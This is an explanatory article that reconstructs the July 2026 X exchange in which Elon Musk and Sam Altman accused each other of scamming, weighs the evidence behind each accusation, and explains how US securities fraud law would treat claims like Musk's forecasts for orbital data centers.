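# The Musk and Altman fraud accusations of July 2026 and the evidence behind them

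## The two companies and the posts of July 11, 2026

On July 11, 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman accused each other of swindling in a series of posts on X, the social network Musk bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter. Musk wrote that Altman had stolen a charity and then Apple's phone technology. Altman wrote that Musk was selling stock-market investors on data centers in space. Both men helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015, and they now run companies that compete for the same customers and much of the same capital. The six main posts total fewer than 100 words, and many reporters changed the wording when they retold them.

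Musk runs SpaceX and the car maker Tesla. He gave OpenAI roughly $44 million, according to Outlook Business' *'Homeboy, You're Obsessed With Me'*, and left its board in 2018. Outlook Business attributes his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla's own work on AI. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a report for Fortune, instead says that he offered to take control of OpenAI, considered folding it into Tesla, and left when the other founders turned him down. In 2023 Musk started a rival company, xAI, which makes the Grok models. He sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 and lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late. He has said he will appeal.

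Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that backs startups, when he and Musk set up OpenAI with several others. He is now OpenAI's chief executive. He and others refused Musk's offer in 2018. In 2025, Musk led a group of investors who tried to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion.

SpaceX launches rockets and sells Starlink satellite internet service. In February 2026 it absorbed xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, and it also owns X. It plans to build orbital data centers, which would be solar-powered satellites carrying computers for AI. In June 2026 SpaceX held its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and its shares now trade on the Nasdaq under the ticker SPCX. It was the largest IPO in history, but reports disagree on how much it raised. Tolomia (2026) put the amount at $75 billion in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are trading barbs*. Richardson gave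 $85.7 billion, and a value of $1.8 trillion for the whole company, in *Sam Altman suggests SpaceX, Musk investment scammers*, an analysis for the Australian newspaper The Nightly. The higher figure may include the extra shares that underwriters can usually sell after a listing, up to 15 percent of the original number, but neither writer explains the difference.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders wanted it "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It has since become a business with for-profit arms, and Musk sued over that change. In June 2026, the month SpaceX went public, OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. In a confidential filing, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews a draft of the registration statement, the S-1, before the public can read it. Tom's Hardware reported talk of a valuation of up to $1 trillion. According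 to Tolomia, OpenAI's finance chief had indicated that the listing might not come until late 2026 or 2027.

By July, SpaceX had been trading for weeks, while OpenAI was still preparing to go public. Some descriptions of the quarrel wrongly say that neither company had gone public yet. On Friday, July 10, the day before the posts, SpaceX shares fell 4.5 percent to $145.30, which Richardson reported was their lowest close since they began trading at $150. By "public market investors", Altman therefore meant people who already owned SpaceX stock or could buy it on Monday morning.

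### The posts in order

X gives each post a serial number that encodes when it was sent. Dividing that number by 2²² and dropping the fraction gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. The earliest post linked in PYMNTS's *Musk and Altman Sling Scam Accusations Following Apple Lawsuit* (2026) has the number 2075886243246649406, which gives 494,929,848,491 milliseconds, or 10:13 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on July 11 (6:13 a.m. in New York). Of the six times calculated this way, four come from links in PYMNTS's report and two from links in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report. All times below are in UTC.

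At 10:13, Musk answered a post about Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI with "Scam Altman strikes again …". Apple had sued the day before, alleging theft of trade secrets. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Revives Feud With Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Musk had also used the nickname in April, after an investigation in The New Yorker questioned Altman's credibility on AI safety.

**At 10:37, Musk** wrote, "He takes scamming to a whole new level". Outlook Business reports this as a reply to a user who wrote that Musk had "warned the world about Scam Altman". Daring Fireball's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk Argue Over Who’s Running the Bigger Scam* (2026), a short blog entry that is mostly a transcript, shows Musk linking to his own post from March, "Sam Altman is super good at scamming". Both accounts could be right if the user had attached the March post. That might also explain why Outlook Business and eWeek's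 *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Reignite Their Feud as AI Rivalry Grows* (2026) mistakenly include the March sentence (with "Scam" for "Sam") in the July exchange.

At 12:52, Musk posted a photograph of Altman captioned "I'm doing this because I love it" and commented, "By 'this' he means scamming". The caption dates from 2023, when Altman was telling a US Senate hearing why he ran OpenAI without a salary or a stake in it, according to Financial News' *Musk Calls Altman a "Scammer," Altman Fires Back With "Pop-Up Shop" Remark* (2026).

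**12:53, Musk.** Just under a minute later: "He might literally love scamming more than any human alive!"

At 16:36, Altman reshared the 10:37 post with a reply: "homeboy you're the one sellling public market investors on short-term space datacenters". He was answering that post's accusation, so "the one" means the one who is scamming. The misspelling "sellling" is Altman's; Quiroz-Gutierrez and Daring Fireball kept it, while most other outlets corrected it without comment. Benzinga notes that Altman had already questioned the practicality of space data centers on the TBPN podcast in May. The reply drew more than 11 million views, according to The Next Web's *‘Scam Altman’*.

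Musk replied at 22:24, nearly six hours later. "We start flying them next year," he wrote. "Maybe you can come see them if your parole officer approves." In a second paragraph, he added, "After stealing an open source AI charity, you then stole all of Apple's phone ..." It ended with "What do you plan for an encore? That's tough to beat." The charity is OpenAI in its original nonprofit form. The Next Web presents the second paragraph as a separate post, but Daring Fireball and Outlook Business both print it as part of the same reply.

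That same weekend, Altman wrote that the surest sign of his new model's quality was that "elon is obsessed with me again", a post that eWeek places after the main exchange. A self-described Tesla fan wrote that Altman feared Apple but not Musk, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *苹果起诉OpenAI 奥特曼：不怕苹果，但很尊重他们* (2026). Altman replied that he was "not afraid of apple" but had "tremendous respect for them", and called it an "s-tier company", gamers' slang for the top rank. The user retorted that Altman respected Apple enough to hire more than 400 people away from it. Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, added that Apple had "Incredible trade secrets as well, some of the best", and Musk replied with a laughing emoji.

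The decoded times match most of the reports but show that a few are wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez correctly dates Altman's reply to Saturday. Benzinga dates the whole exchange to Sunday, while Richardson dates Altman's post to Sunday and Musk's reply to Monday. Sydney time would explain Richardson's date for Altman's post, but not for Musk's reply, because it was still Sunday there when Musk replied. The coverage also reflects the long gap before the parole remark. The Financial News report, timestamped just after midnight UTC if its clock is Korean, ends its account with Altman's reply and doesn't mention parole. Benzinga's report, timestamped about three and a half hours into July 12, quotes the remark.

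### What the reports changed

Musk wrote "scamming", but several outlets changed it to "fraud", which is also a legal claim with specific elements that must be proved. ChannelNews' *Musk And Altman Are At It Again Over Apple’s OpenAI Lawsuit* says Musk accused Altman of taking fraud "to a whole new level", leaving the substituted word outside the quotation marks. The Next Web describes the two men as "calling each other frauds". Translations also shifted the meaning. Dexter (2026), in *Альтман «вывел мошенничество на совершенно новый уровень»*, used the ordinary Russian word for swindling, which is also the name of the offense in Russia's criminal code. 鲍, in the Chinese report *苹果起诉OpenAI，马斯克“他就是个大骗子*, likewise translated the word as fraud and explained that Musk meant OpenAI's business conduct toward its users and customers, though his post mentions neither group.

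None of these changes is absurd, since a scam is a dishonest scheme and a serious one may well be a fraud. But Musk has used "Scam Altman" as a nickname for months, mainly because "Scam" rhymes with "Sam", so a reader who sees only the word "fraud" will think he made a more definite charge than he did.

Fortune's headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez's report is also wrong to describe the two men as accusing each other of scamming investors. Of the posts the report quotes, only Altman's mentions investors. The victims in Musk's posts are a charity and Apple, and his four earlier posts that day name no victim. Whether OpenAI has misled its investors is a fair question, and Musk may believe that it has, but he did not write that on July 11.

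Altman's reply has also been misreported. He never used the word "scam"; the accusation comes from the post he was answering. He also gave no date, although Richardson describes him as attacking the claim that SpaceX could operate data centers in space by 2028. Financial News took "short-term" to mean temporary, as its headline about a "pop-up shop" suggests. Altman almost certainly meant data centers that would be ready soon, because he had earlier argued, in criticism the same article summarizes, that they could not work at a meaningful scale before 2030. Musk also read him that way, since he answered with a date.

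Tolomia softened Musk's last post, writing that Musk had accused Altman of moving from the charity to "targeting" Apple's technology. Musk used the past tense "stole", followed by "all", and addressed Altman directly. Apple's complaint names as defendants OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. Free Press Journal's *'He Might Literally Love Scamming More Than Any Human Alive'* is one of the few reports to point out that neither Musk nor Altman is a party to the case.

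### The parole remark

Parole is the supervised release of prisoners before their sentence ends, so only a convicted person has a parole officer. Some readers took Musk half seriously. According to Dexter's summary line, Musk thinks Altman faces prison. Richardson wrote of imprisonment for "unspecified offences" and added that The Nightly did not suggest Altman was guilty of any. Benzinga guessed that Musk was alluding to his own lawsuit over OpenAI's charity, but that was a civil case, which cannot lead to a prison sentence, and Musk had lost it.

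Altman faced no criminal case that Musk's remark could have referred to. Webull's *Elon Musk Dubs Him 'Scam Altman' Not Sam*, an article for investors, says so explicitly and treats the remark as an insult. IBTimes UK's *'If Your Parole Officer Approves'* (2026) calls it a joke and correctly describes Apple's lawsuit as civil. Musk does seem to have used the language of crime elsewhere that weekend. Financial News quotes him mocking a report on the Apple lawsuit with the words "They really put a lot of effort into committing this crime". That wording is probably approximate, since the same article turns "takes scamming" into "has taken scams", apparently by translating it into Korean and back.

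The closest thing to a criminal case was an investigation of OpenAI that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened in April 2026. He alleged that ChatGPT had advised the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Uthmeier was considering whether the company could be criminally liable, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). The documents he requested, listed in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, included charts of OpenAI's executives and directors on three dates, so the investigation could in principle extend to individuals. It had not led to any charge against Altman when Musk posted.

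Florida sued OpenAI and Altman by name in June, Tom's Hardware reported. In the civil suit, the state seeks damages and an end to practices that it calls deceptive and dangerous. When the Florida Attorney General's office announced the suit, it said that the criminal investigation was continuing. In late September, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reported a further step in the civil case and still described the criminal investigation as a look at possible charges.

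In May the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts between his personal investments and his work for OpenAI. Such a letter opens a congressional inquiry, but Congress cannot prosecute anyone. Altman was the alleged victim in the one criminal prosecution from those months that centered on him. In April, prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texas man with attempted murder for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026).

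## What Musk and Altman each accuse the other of

In their July posts, Musk and Altman each shortened an argument he had already made at greater length. Musk's argument is about Altman's character. He thinks Altman repeatedly promises one thing to win people's trust and then does another. Altman thinks Musk is selling investors on a date he can't meet, and that Musk attacks OpenAI because he failed to get control of it.

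### Musk's case against Altman

Before he used "Scam Altman", Musk was calling Altman "Swindly Sam" by December 2024. *Elon Musk is ratcheting up his attacks on his old partner* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) likened that name to Donald Trump's nicknames for his opponents. Musk had explained why in an interview that October with Tucker Carlson, the former Fox host, saying that he trusted neither OpenAI nor Altman and that the most powerful AI in the world should not belong to "someone who is not trustworthy".

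Musk's nickname for Altman, "Scam Altman", dates from at least February 2025, when Altman turned down the $97.4 billion bid and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead. Musk first replied "swindler", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says Elon Musk is not a happy person*. According to Quartz, he then wrote "Scam Altman" in two further posts. Fortune (2026) called the nickname new when the trial over OpenAI's charity opened in April 2026, but Musk had already used it 14 months earlier.

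One of those two posts included a clip from the 2023 Senate hearing that later supplied the caption for Musk's July 11 photograph. When a senator asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, he said no, and that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Musk used the testimony again two weeks after the post, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk revives ‘Scam Altman’ jibe for OpenAI CEO* (2025). Musk sees the testimony as typical of what he accuses Altman of. Altman reassured Congress that he had no stake in the company, and it then grew into one of the most valuable in the world under his control. The clip doesn't show that Altman's answer was false when he gave it.

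The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk reignites feud with Sam Altman after OpenAI controversy surfaces* recounts that Musk returned to the nickname in June 2025, after the release of The OpenAI Files, a report critical of the company's governance, profit model and safety practices. In the March 2026 post quoted by Daring Fireball, he called Altman "super good at scamming". Such skill would explain how Altman won over a donor as experienced as Musk. Musk had made the same point in court, where he alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, "manipulated" him into helping to create OpenAI by "preying on Musk's humanitarian concern" about the dangers of AI (Fortune, 2024).

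Musk has also accused OpenAI of announcing money it did not have. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion. Musk replied that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company in the deal, had "well under $10B secured", according to Fortune (2025). Altman answered that what was good for the country was not always best for Musk's companies.

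Musk has never set all this out in one place, but the argument is stronger because it alleges more than one broken promise. A single broken promise can have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's explanation for the charity is that advanced AI turned out to cost far more than donors would give. Several broken promises, made to different people about different things, would be harder to explain that way. To show such a pattern, Musk needed evidence from people other than himself.

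### The New Yorker investigation and the 2023 dismissal

He found some in April 2026, when The New Yorker published a 16,000-word article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that asked whether Altman could be trusted. Farrow wrote on X that he had worked on it for a year and a half. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that he and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people, read previously undisclosed internal memos, and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague.

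Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who later left and co-founded the rival Anthropic, were among those who wrote the memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of OpenAI's directors took the memos as proof against Altman. Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article also examined how he sells OpenAI's products to regulators, world leaders and investors, which they discussed again with the legal scholar Kate Klonick in a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

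Sutskever and Amodei compiled the memos while they still worked at OpenAI, so their later founding of competing companies can't explain what they wrote, although friction inside OpenAI might. The memos are better evidence for Musk's view than anything Musk has written, but they concern how Altman dealt with his colleagues. They don't establish that Altman deceived a donor in 2015 or approved the taking of Apple's secrets.

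The memos are directly relevant to November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, gave some in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company. The second example is close to the Senate testimony Musk keeps reposting. OpenAI says Altman owned the fund only as a legal formality and had no financial interest in it.

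Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him. A law firm, WilmerHale, then reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and reported in March 2024 that the old board had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The firm also found that the decision had not come from concerns about safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. Given that finding, Musk can fairly cite the board's loss of trust, but not the dismissal as proof that the board found Altman had cheated investors.

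Musk defended Sutskever at the time. Most of his posts about the dismissal were laughing emojis, but he also wrote that he was "very worried" and that Sutskever "has a good moral compass" and would not have acted so drastically unless he felt he had to, according to Fortune (2023). A day later, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in it. Musk had launched Grok that same month, so he was already competing with OpenAI.

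By April 2026 Musk also had a trial to win. The day before opening statements, he posted more than two dozen attacks on OpenAI and its leaders, and he appears to have boosted the New Yorker article to his 240 million followers on X. Shopifreaks' *Elon Musk posted more than two dozen times on X attacking OpenAI* (2026) describes a label marking the post as boosted by his account. Semana's *Elon Musk insultó a OpenAI y lanzó duro ataque contra Sam Altman* (2026) reported that he insulted OpenAI's top executives again at the end of August, after the July exchange.

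Altman replied to the investigation in a blog post, according to AI Directory. Improve the News' *New Yorker Publishes 18-Month Sam Altman Investigation*, which presents opposing readings side by side, reports that his defenders see him as a pioneer who has been unusually open about the risks of AI. That defense doesn't address whether he misled the board, since someone can be frank about AI's dangers and still do so. The WilmerHale review and the employees' support are stronger points in his favor, though the employees had money at stake because a sale of their shares was pending when the board acted.

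### Altman's case against Musk

Altman first objected to orbital data centers on engineering and cost grounds. In late January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million of them. Days later, when SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to produce computing power for AI "within 2 to 3 years". He wanted to launch a million tons of satellites a year, each ton carrying 100 kilowatts of computing, which would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually.

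In New Delhi that February, Altman told the Indian Express that "with the current landscape", the idea of putting data centers in orbit was "ridiculous", though it would "make sense someday". Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'* gives his reasons: launches cost too much, and a broken part in orbit is hard to fix. He concluded that orbital data centers would not "matter at scale this decade".

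Altman was milder on the TBPN podcast, in remarks that outlets reported in May. "I wish Elon luck," he said, and suggested that data centers under the sea would be easier to build and cool than ones in orbit, according to Telecom Live's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman disagrees with Elon Musk’s ‘big data centre’ idea*. He was probably talking to OpenAI employees, since OpenAI (2026) had announced on April 2 that it had acquired the show.

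SpaceX's IPO in June turned a disagreement about engineering into an accusation of scamming. A bad forecast mostly hurts whoever spends money on it, but a company that raises money from the public on the same forecast passes the risk to its shareholders. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) covered in February, Musk spoke openly about wanting the greater funds available in public markets. The strongest version of Altman's case is that Musk knows orbital computing will matter only in the 2030s but is selling it as a business of the 2020s. Altman has offered no evidence about what Musk knows.

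Altman had earlier been more open to the idea. On a podcast in 2025 he said, "Maybe we put [data centers] in space." Later that year he reportedly considered putting billions of dollars into Stoke Space, a Seattle startup developing a reusable rocket, so that he could deploy data centers in orbit, but no deal followed. Gizmodo's *Heated Rivals Musk and Altman Disagree on One More Thing* describes the February interview as a change of heart and raises the possibility that the failed deal or Musk's plans prompted it. The two positions are compatible, though, because Altman could have wanted a rocket company for the 2030s and still thought 2028 was too early.

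The other half of Altman's case is about Musk's motive. According to OpenAI, Musk told its team in 2018 that their "probability of success was zero" and that he would build a competitor inside Tesla. An account in the Greek newspaper To Vima describes him as upset at having no part in ChatGPT's later success, and notes that the AI company he founded within months of it was also for-profit. Altman said in late 2024 that Musk had picked similar fights with Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, and that this one was "about OpenAI doing really well". When an interviewer asked two months later whether Musk's bid for OpenAI came from insecurity, Altman answered, "Probably his whole life is from a position of insecurity." On the first day of the trial, OpenAI called the lawsuit a "baseless and jealous bid to derail a competitor", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI CEO Sam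 Altman of 'Stealing a Charity'*.

The bid and the for-profit rival make this account of Musk's motives plausible, but his accusation could be true even if he is jealous. Before trial, Musk tried to remove the suspicion by promising to seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controls, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo OpenAI's conversion, and either order would have helped xAI regardless of who received the money.

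### The supposed victims and their losses

An accusation of scamming needs to identify a victim, a misleading statement and a loss. The July 11 posts include few of these details, so most of the entries below come from what each man said earlier.

| Accusation | Supposed victim | Misleading statement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman stole a charity | Musk as a donor, and the public | OpenAI would remain a nonprofit for humanity's benefit | Musk's donations, and the assets the charity should have kept |
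| Altman stole Apple's phone technology | Apple | Musk cites none | The value of the secrets, on which Musk put no figure |
| Altman only pretends to work for love | Senators and the public | He had no equity in OpenAI | None that Musk has identified |
| Musk sells investors on orbital data centers | People who bought SpaceX shares | Orbital computing will be cheapest within two to three years | Whatever part of the share price depends on that forecast |

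Musk's charity accusation is the most fully developed, but he has stopped trying to prove the part about deception. Estimates of his donations run from about $38 million to more than $44 million, and he sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that he dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, saying he wanted to "streamline" the case. Of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, two went to trial: unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Neither requires proof that Altman lied. Dropping a claim can be a sound tactic and is not an admission, but in July Musk was making an accusation on X that he had chosen not to argue before a jury in April.

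The Apple accusation is one of theft, which needs no false statement at all. "Scam" fits it badly.

If Altman's accusation is right, the victims are SpaceX's investors, whose losses so far are small. Someone who bought shares when trading opened and held them until July 10 was down about 3 percent, and nothing ties that fall to data centers. Investors could lose much more. The Nightly said the central question for them is whether orbital data centers can become a viable business fast enough to justify the expectations built into SpaceX's valuation.

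### Where they disagree about the facts

Each man would profit if people believed him. Musk's company sells Grok in competition with ChatGPT and needs investors to accept its plans for data centers in orbit. Altman is preparing OpenAI's IPO and has committed the company to enormous data centers on the ground. Those would look like a poor investment if data centers in orbit became cheaper by 2029.

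They agree on more than the posts suggest. Neither disputes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now has for-profit arms, and both expect orbital data centers to make sense eventually. Even Musk's reply that flights start in 2027 doesn't contradict Altman, who had denied only that they would matter at scale this decade. Google also hopes to launch a prototype as soon as 2027. The disagreements of fact are narrower:

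1. Did Altman promise Musk that OpenAI would never convert to a for-profit company, and did he mean it? Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said in January 2026 that a jury would have to decide whether he made that promise, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). The May verdict left the question open, as eWeek notes.
2. Did Musk object to a for-profit OpenAI as such, or only to one that he did not control?
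3. Did OpenAI obtain and use Apple's secrets, and did Altman know? The company says it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".
4. How much computing will SpaceX have in orbit, and at what cost, by the end of the decade? Musk's February estimate implies that orbit becomes the cheapest option between early 2028 and early 2029.
5. When SpaceX sold its shares, did Musk have good reason to believe his own dates, and did the company tell buyers how uncertain they were?

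## What the law counts as fraud and what it counts as insult

In securities cases, American courts ask a question close to whether Musk had good reason to believe the dates he gave. But an investor who sues must also prove several other things, and can lose by failing to prove any one of them. "Scam" has no settled legal meaning, so posting the word carries much less legal risk than telling investors something false.

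### Securities fraud

The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. It covers false statements made in connection with buying or selling shares, whether in a filing, an interview or a post on X. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects 'Price Inflation' Theory of Pleading and Proving Loss Causation* lists what the Supreme Court says an investor must prove: a material misstatement or omission, scienter (a wrongful state of mind), a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss.

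A **material misstatement** is a statement that was false or misleading when the speaker made it and that a reasonable investor would probably have thought important. Vague enthusiasm, which lawyers call puffery, is not material. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter to the company, so a modest chance of an enormous new business can be material.

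**Scienter** is the intent to deceive, though lower courts also accept a high degree of recklessness about the truth. An honest mistake is not fraud, however foolish. Since 1995, investors have had to set out specific facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand the company's documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the guilty explanation must be at least as compelling as any innocent one. Suits over missed forecasts often fail this test because defendants can nearly always offer optimism as an innocent explanation.

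**Reliance** would be hard to prove if every investor had to show they had read the statement. *Basic* allowed courts to presume reliance under a theory called fraud on the market. The price of a widely traded share reflects public information, including false information, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the falsehood indirectly. Open Casebook calls this theory the foundation of most securities class actions. The Justice Department has described the presumption as rebuttable, and a defendant can defeat it by showing that the statement did not move the price.

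Investors who sue for securities fraud must show that the fraud caused them a loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), investors said they had overpaid for shares because the company had misled them about an asthma spray device. The Supreme Court held that "an inflated purchase price" was not enough, according to the text published by FindLaw. Someone who overpays and then sells at the same inflated price has lost nothing. Investors must show that the price later fell because the truth came out, rather than because of a weak market or other bad news.

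Ordinary fraud under state law, which Musk dropped as a claim against Altman before trial, has nearly the same elements. A broken promise is fraud only if the person who made it did not intend to keep it at the time. If he changed his mind later, he may have breached a contract or a trust instead.

### False registration statements

Investors have a much easier claim when the false statement is in an S-1 registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if it contained an untrue statement of material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove intent to defraud or reliance on the statement, as Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* explains. The company is liable even for an honest error. Directors, underwriters and the officers who signed can escape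 liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. If the defendants argue that the shares fell for some other reason, they must prove it.

Section 11 is narrower than Rule 10b-5 in other ways. It doesn't cover posts or interviews. Damages are measured from no higher than the offering price, so an investor who paid more on the first day of trading can't recover the amount above the offering price. A unanimous 2023 Supreme Court decision also requires buyers to trace their shares to the registration statement. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets* that this requirement may make claims difficult after a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without a conventional IPO. SpaceX held a conventional IPO, which makes tracing easier until insiders start selling unregistered shares into the same market.

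An investor must sue within a year of discovering the falsehood, and in any case within three years of the offering. Law360's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Launch SpaceX's Record $75B IPO* reported that SpaceX priced its shares on June 11, 2026, so the last date for a claim is around June 2029. Musk estimated in February that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing "within 2 to 3 years," a period that ends only about four months before that deadline.

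### Forecasts and opinions

Congress has protected forward-looking statements from private lawsuits since 1995. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* covers financial projections and management's "plans and objectives" for future operations. A company or executive avoids liability if the forecast was labeled as one and came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. An executive who gave no warning can therefore still win if he was merely reckless. A matching section of the U.S. Code covers claims under Rule 10b-5.

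This safe harbor excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering" and protects only companies that already file regular public reports. The usual explanation for excluding IPOs is that investors have no earlier public forecasts to compare with a newcomer's, and that the newcomer's owners have the most to gain from exaggerating. SpaceX therefore had no statutory protection for the forecasts in its S-1, but gained it for most later ones.

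Warnings in an S-1 still help, because judges had developed their own protection for forecasts before Congress acted. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, specific warnings may keep a forecast from misleading a reasonable investor. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that both public and private companies can use the doctrine, though generally only if they did not intend to deceive. A warning that something "may" go wrong does little to protect a company that knows it already has. SpaceX told buyers not to place "undue reliance" on its market-size forecasts in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but such general language counts for less than a warning about the particular technology.

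The U.S. Supreme Court set out a separate rule for opinions in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that an opinion the company sincerely holds is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It said Section 11 of the Securities Act does not invite investors to "Monday morning quarterback" a company's opinions, a phrase quoted in Alston & Bird's *Supreme Court Limits Liability for Opinion Statements in Registration Statements* (2015).

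A statement of opinion can still mislead by omission. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* (2015) explains that a company can be liable if it leaves out facts about what it knew, or how it had looked into the matter, that conflict with what a reasonable investor would expect. Justice Elena Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. SpaceX would be in a comparable position if it said orbital computing would soon be cheapest after its own engineers had concluded the opposite. Outside engineers can show that a forecast was unlikely to come true, but only SpaceX's internal records could show that the company didn't believe it.

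### What criminal fraud adds

Musk's parole remark implied a criminal conviction. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury, while an investor in a civil case needs to show only that his account is more likely true than not. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully or intended to defraud, so carelessness isn't enough, but they don't have to show that anyone relied on the lie or lost money. The maximum sentence is 20 years for wire fraud and 25 for one of the federal securities fraud offenses.

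Executives have gone to trial for promoting technology that doesn't work. In 2022 a jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric truck company Nikola, of fraud for misleading small investors in interviews and on social media. He was sentenced to four years in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025. But Milton had lied about what Nikola's trucks could already do, which is easier to disprove than a prediction about a future date. As for the parole officer, Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed after November 1, 1987, so people who leave federal prison today usually report to a probation officer.

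### An example: "We start flying them next year"

Suppose that 2027 ends with no data center in orbit, SpaceX's shares fall, and someone who bought them on Monday, July 13, 2026 sues Musk over his reply to Altman. That investor would have to prove all of the following:

1. Musk's statement was false on July 11, 2026. Missing the date wouldn't be enough, because he was describing a plan. The investor would need to show that SpaceX had no such plan or that Musk didn't believe in it. "Flying them" is also loose enough that a single test satellite might make the statement true.
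2. The date was important to a reasonable investor. Musk would answer that he had been giving similar dates for months, so the post added nothing new.
3. Musk actually knew that the statement was false. He attached no warning to the post, so he would have to rely on the part of the safe harbor that protects speakers who lacked this knowledge.
4. The investor bought after the post, at a price that the post had affected.
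5. The price fell because investors learned the truth about the schedule.

Rule 10b-5 protects only buyers and sellers, so an investor who already owned shares and kept them could not sue under it. Altman could not sue under it either unless he had traded the stock.

An investor could make a weak argument that the safe harbor doesn't apply. The post came 30 days after SpaceX priced its IPO, and the underwriters' option to buy extra shares also lasted 30 days, so Musk might still have been speaking "in connection with" the offering. In that case, recklessness would be enough. But Musk was answering an insult, and companies have to keep updating their prospectuses for only 25 days after an IPO, according to Peinsipp, Avina and colleagues (2026), lawyers who want the SEC to abolish that requirement. For SpaceX, the 25 days ended on July 6.

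Actual knowledge would probably be the hardest point to prove. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), shareholders sued over Tesla's goal of building 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, which it missed by about six months. They alleged that employees had warned Musk the goal was impossible. A federal appeals court still treated the goal as a protected forecast and refused to revive the suit.

SpaceX's shareholders face a further obstacle because the company's bylaws bar class actions and jury trials. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains the arrangement in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Shareholders must first take every dispute to the Texas Business Court. That court can't hear claims under Rule 10b-5, because Congress gave the federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over them, so these go to arbitration.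 Section 11 claims stay in the Texas court. If more than three shareholders bring similar claims in arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait, and the result of the first doesn't bind the others.

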